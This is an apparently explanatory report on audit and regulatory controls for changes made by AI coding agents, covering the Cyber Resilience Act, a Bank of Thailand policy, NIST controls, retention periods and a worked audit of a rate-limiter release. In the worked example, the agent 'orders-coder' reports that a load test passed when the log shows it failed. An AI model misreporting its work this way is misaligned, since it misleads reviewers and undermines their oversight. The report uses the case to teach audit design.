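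Auditors usually test a sample. At 155 pull requests a week, the shop would make about 8,000 changes a year. If 5% of them lacked a valid approval, the chance that a random sample of 25 would include none of those is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

The auditor would therefore miss the problem more than a quarter of the time. With signed approvals and build provenance, a program could check all 8,000 instead. It should start from the images that ran in production, because a list of approved pull requests leaves out any change that reached production without one.

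### Components under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that companies place on the EU market. It doesn't normally cover a website alone, but it could cover the shop's mobile app. If it does, the orders service might be covered too, because the Act includes remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs for one of its functions.

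Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The main duties, which begin on 11 December 2027, include listing the product's components in a machine-readable format and handling vulnerabilities throughout the support period. Kainan and Hershman point out that the Act doesn't specify an agent session log. It also doesn't require a reviewer other than the author, so Lind's approval of her own agent's work wouldn't break a rule on independence. The shop would still have to show that the product met the security requirements.

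Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they use third-party components. Coding agents make this harder because they often choose and install libraries themselves. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether agents check where software came from. The study ran 1,920 trials in which three models were asked to install six research software projects, each model with and without an approval step before every command. Most copies of the projects came with a signature, a build attestation, a component list or a statement of official channels, and some had the wrong signer.

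The assistants opened any of this information before installing in only 9 trials, or 0.5%, and never ran a command to verify it. Adding an approval step didn't change that. In a smaller test with three more capable models, the most expensive one also verified nothing. The trials used research software installed from a local copy, so the rate may differ for ordinary web libraries. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an approved install command as evidence of due diligence. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant must do the verification. For the shop, this could be a build step that rejects any library without a valid signature from the expected publisher.

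### The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy

The Bank of Thailand, the country's central bank, issued a policy on AI risk in September 2025. According to Kang, it requires companies to have human participation or oversight whenever they use AI for strategic functions, such as approving credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals and transfers. The policy also calls for controls on data, testing, explainability and security throughout an AI system's life.

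It is less clear whether this covers an agent that only writes the software for such a function. Suppose an agent changes a bank's fixed rule for approving transfers, and the finished rule contains no AI. Kang thinks human oversight is also needed during development, because the bank remains responsible for the code. This is sensible advice for a bank, but it is hard to reconcile with how he reads the rest of the policy. He leaves out the requirement that banks tell customers about their use of AI, because GAIE governs development and not customer-facing systems. If the policy covers only AI in use, the same reasoning could exclude the human oversight requirement.

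Kang says neither the Bank of Thailand's examiners nor any bank's compliance staff have validated his mapping. A bank that uses agents for this work should check with its supervisor and, in the meantime, record a person's approval of both the rule and its release. Kang's account of the policy does not suggest that this person must be independent of the engineer who prompted the agent.

### NIST's work on agent identity and logging

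In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on standards for AI agents. GitLab (2026) overstates what the launch provides when it tells government customers that they now have "a formal reference" for how agents should be authenticated, authorised and logged. That month, a NIST centre also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation to gather comments, but the paper doesn't set requirements that an auditor could test.

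For now, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more useful. US agencies already have to apply it, and three of its controls fit the shop's problem well. CM-3 covers the review, approval and recording of changes, AC-5 covers separation of duties, and AU-10 requires evidence that a person, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. A delegated token that names both Lind and `orders-coder` is a natural way to meet AU-10. Under AC-5, the organisation decides which duties to separate, so it has to state its own rule that the person who prompts an agent can't approve the result.

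Kainan and Hershman also quote a voluntary standard from OWASP, a software security foundation, that comes closer to describing an approval record. Companies that follow it log the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision when an AI system takes a security-critical action on its own initiative. ASU's signed receipts would cover most of this.

### Requirements, controls and records

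Few companies would have to meet all of these requirements, but the same controls can answer several of them:

| Requirement | Control that answers it | Record produced | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: logs of a high-risk system | Automatic logging to a store that the operators can't edit | Event log, with its latest hash value lodged outside | That the log includes every relevant event |
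| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: competent oversight | A named person who can stop the system | Appointment, training and interventions | That someone who never intervened was paying attention |
| AI Act, Article 17: quality management | Written procedures, enforced by gates | Procedures, reviews and test results | That the procedures were good enough |
| DORA: independent approval of changes | Release approval by someone outside the team | Request and approval under different names and roles | That the approver made an independent judgement |
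| PCI DSS: manual review by a non-author | A rule that bars both the author and the prompting engineer | Review attestation and a manager's approval | That the reviewer read the code carefully |
| US financial audits: an effective change control | Admission control for every deployment | All deployments, matched with approvals | That the approver was competent to judge each change |
| Cyber Resilience Act: known components | A build step that lists and verifies libraries | Component list and verification results | That the components have no undiscovered flaws |
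| Bank of Thailand: human involvement in strategic functions | A person's approval of the rule and its release | Signed approvals | That the policy covers coding agents at all |
| NIST's AU-10: evidence of who acted | Separate identities and delegated tokens | Log entries that name the agent and the person | That the person knew what the agent was doing |

The retention periods vary more than the controls:

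| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system under the AI Act | Six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise |
| A provider's technical and quality documents under the AI Act | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Technical documentation under the Cyber Resilience Act | Ten years after the product goes on the market, or the support period if that is longer |
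| Audit logs under PCI DSS | Twelve months, with the last three immediately available |
| Logs under DORA | No fixed number; the company sets a period that fits its risks |
| An outside auditor's own papers in a US financial audit | Seven years |

None of these periods applies to every agent transcript. But if a transcript is the only record of the commands an agent ran on a payment system, an assessor could treat it as an audit log, and the shop couldn't delete it after 90 days. It would be better to log those commands separately, so the shop could keep that log for a year and delete the transcript, which may contain personal data, much sooner.

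### An audit request for the limiter

Suppose the shop is listed in the United States and sells in Europe. It has also appointed Ruth Haas as release manager, and she isn't on the orders team. After the sale on Saturday 17 October, an auditor makes this request:

> Show that the version of the orders service that ran during the sale was tested and approved before release by authorised and competent people, independently of whoever requested or wrote it.

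The auditor and the shop would work backwards from production:

1. **What ran during the sale?** The cluster's log shows that image `71d0…` started on Wednesday at 15:00 and was still running on Saturday. The logs of container commands and configuration changes contain nothing that would have altered the limiter.
2. **Where did the image come from?** The build service's signed provenance gives commit `e5a3…`.
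3. **Which version did a reviewer approve?** The review attestation connects `e5a3…` with `c07a…`, which Brandt approved at 10:58.
4. **Were the approvers authorised and independent?** The team lists for that day show Brandt as a code reviewer and Haas as release manager. Lind requested the change and `orders-coder` wrote it, so neither approver did either.
5. **Did the approvals come first?** Haas approved this image for production at 14:32. Admission control required both approvals, and nobody used the emergency override or changed the policy that day.
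6. **Did the change pass its tests?** The agent lowered the limiter's floor to 0.01 at 10:49. The session log shows that the load test failed at 10:52, and no later run appears in any log.
7. **Were the approvers competent?** Brandt's training records are up to date. The auditor asks him why he approved the change six minutes after a failed test.

The first five answers come from records that a program can compare. The sixth shows a problem that can't be seen from the approvals alone. The shop hadn't made the load test a required check, so the change could go ahead without passing it. As a result, the limiter ran during the sale with the wrong floor.

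Brandt might say that he saw the failure and blamed the test client, which could be true, but he left no comment. Or he might have believed the agent, which reported in its last message that the test had passed. In either case, the auditor can conclude that the approval control worked as designed and that the testing control failed. The auditor would next find out how many other releases followed a failed test, because one exception could be a slip, but fifty would mean that the organization doesn't really control testing.

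A good answer to the seventh question wouldn't make up for a poor answer to the sixth, because Brandt may know a great deal about rate limiters and still have missed the changed number.

### Who controlled the change and who had the idea

An auditor asks who controlled the change's effect on customers, and a patent court asks who had the idea. The shop's release service could produce this record for the auditor:

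```
image:         sha256: 71d0…
requested by:  a.lind
written by:    agents/orders-coder
reviewed by:   t.brandt, commit c07a…, 10:58 UTC
released by:   r.haas, release manager, 14:32 UTC
started:       15:00 UTC
fallback:      sha256: 5c19…
signed by:     release.shop.example
```

This and the records behind it are enough to establish control. They show that two authorised people other than the requester approved an identified version before it started, and that the company could return to the previous one. Haas didn't need to be able to explain the formula, as long as her job was to decide whether the release was safe and she had the evidence to do so.

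The record is almost useless for a patent, because it doesn't show who thought of lowering the limit as the queue grows. "Requested by" could even mislead a court, because people can request a result without knowing how to achieve it.

Conversely, the formula page that Lind sent to Brandt on 13 October would be strong evidence of conception, but an auditor couldn't use it to show control because it predates the code and doesn't show what the agent built or who released it.

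The two purposes can also conflict. To support a patent, the shop would want to show that Lind supplied the complete idea and that the agent only turned it into code. But the more of the design she supplied, the harder it is to present her as an independent reviewer of the code. If the shop tells its PCI DSS assessor that the agent was the author and Lind only reviewed its work, a company accused of infringing the patent could use that statement to challenge her claim to be the inventor.

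The shop can avoid this by having someone else approve the code and by recording separately who proposed each part of the design, who asked for the change, who reviewed it and who released it. A single "author" field doesn't hold enough information for both an auditor and a patent court.
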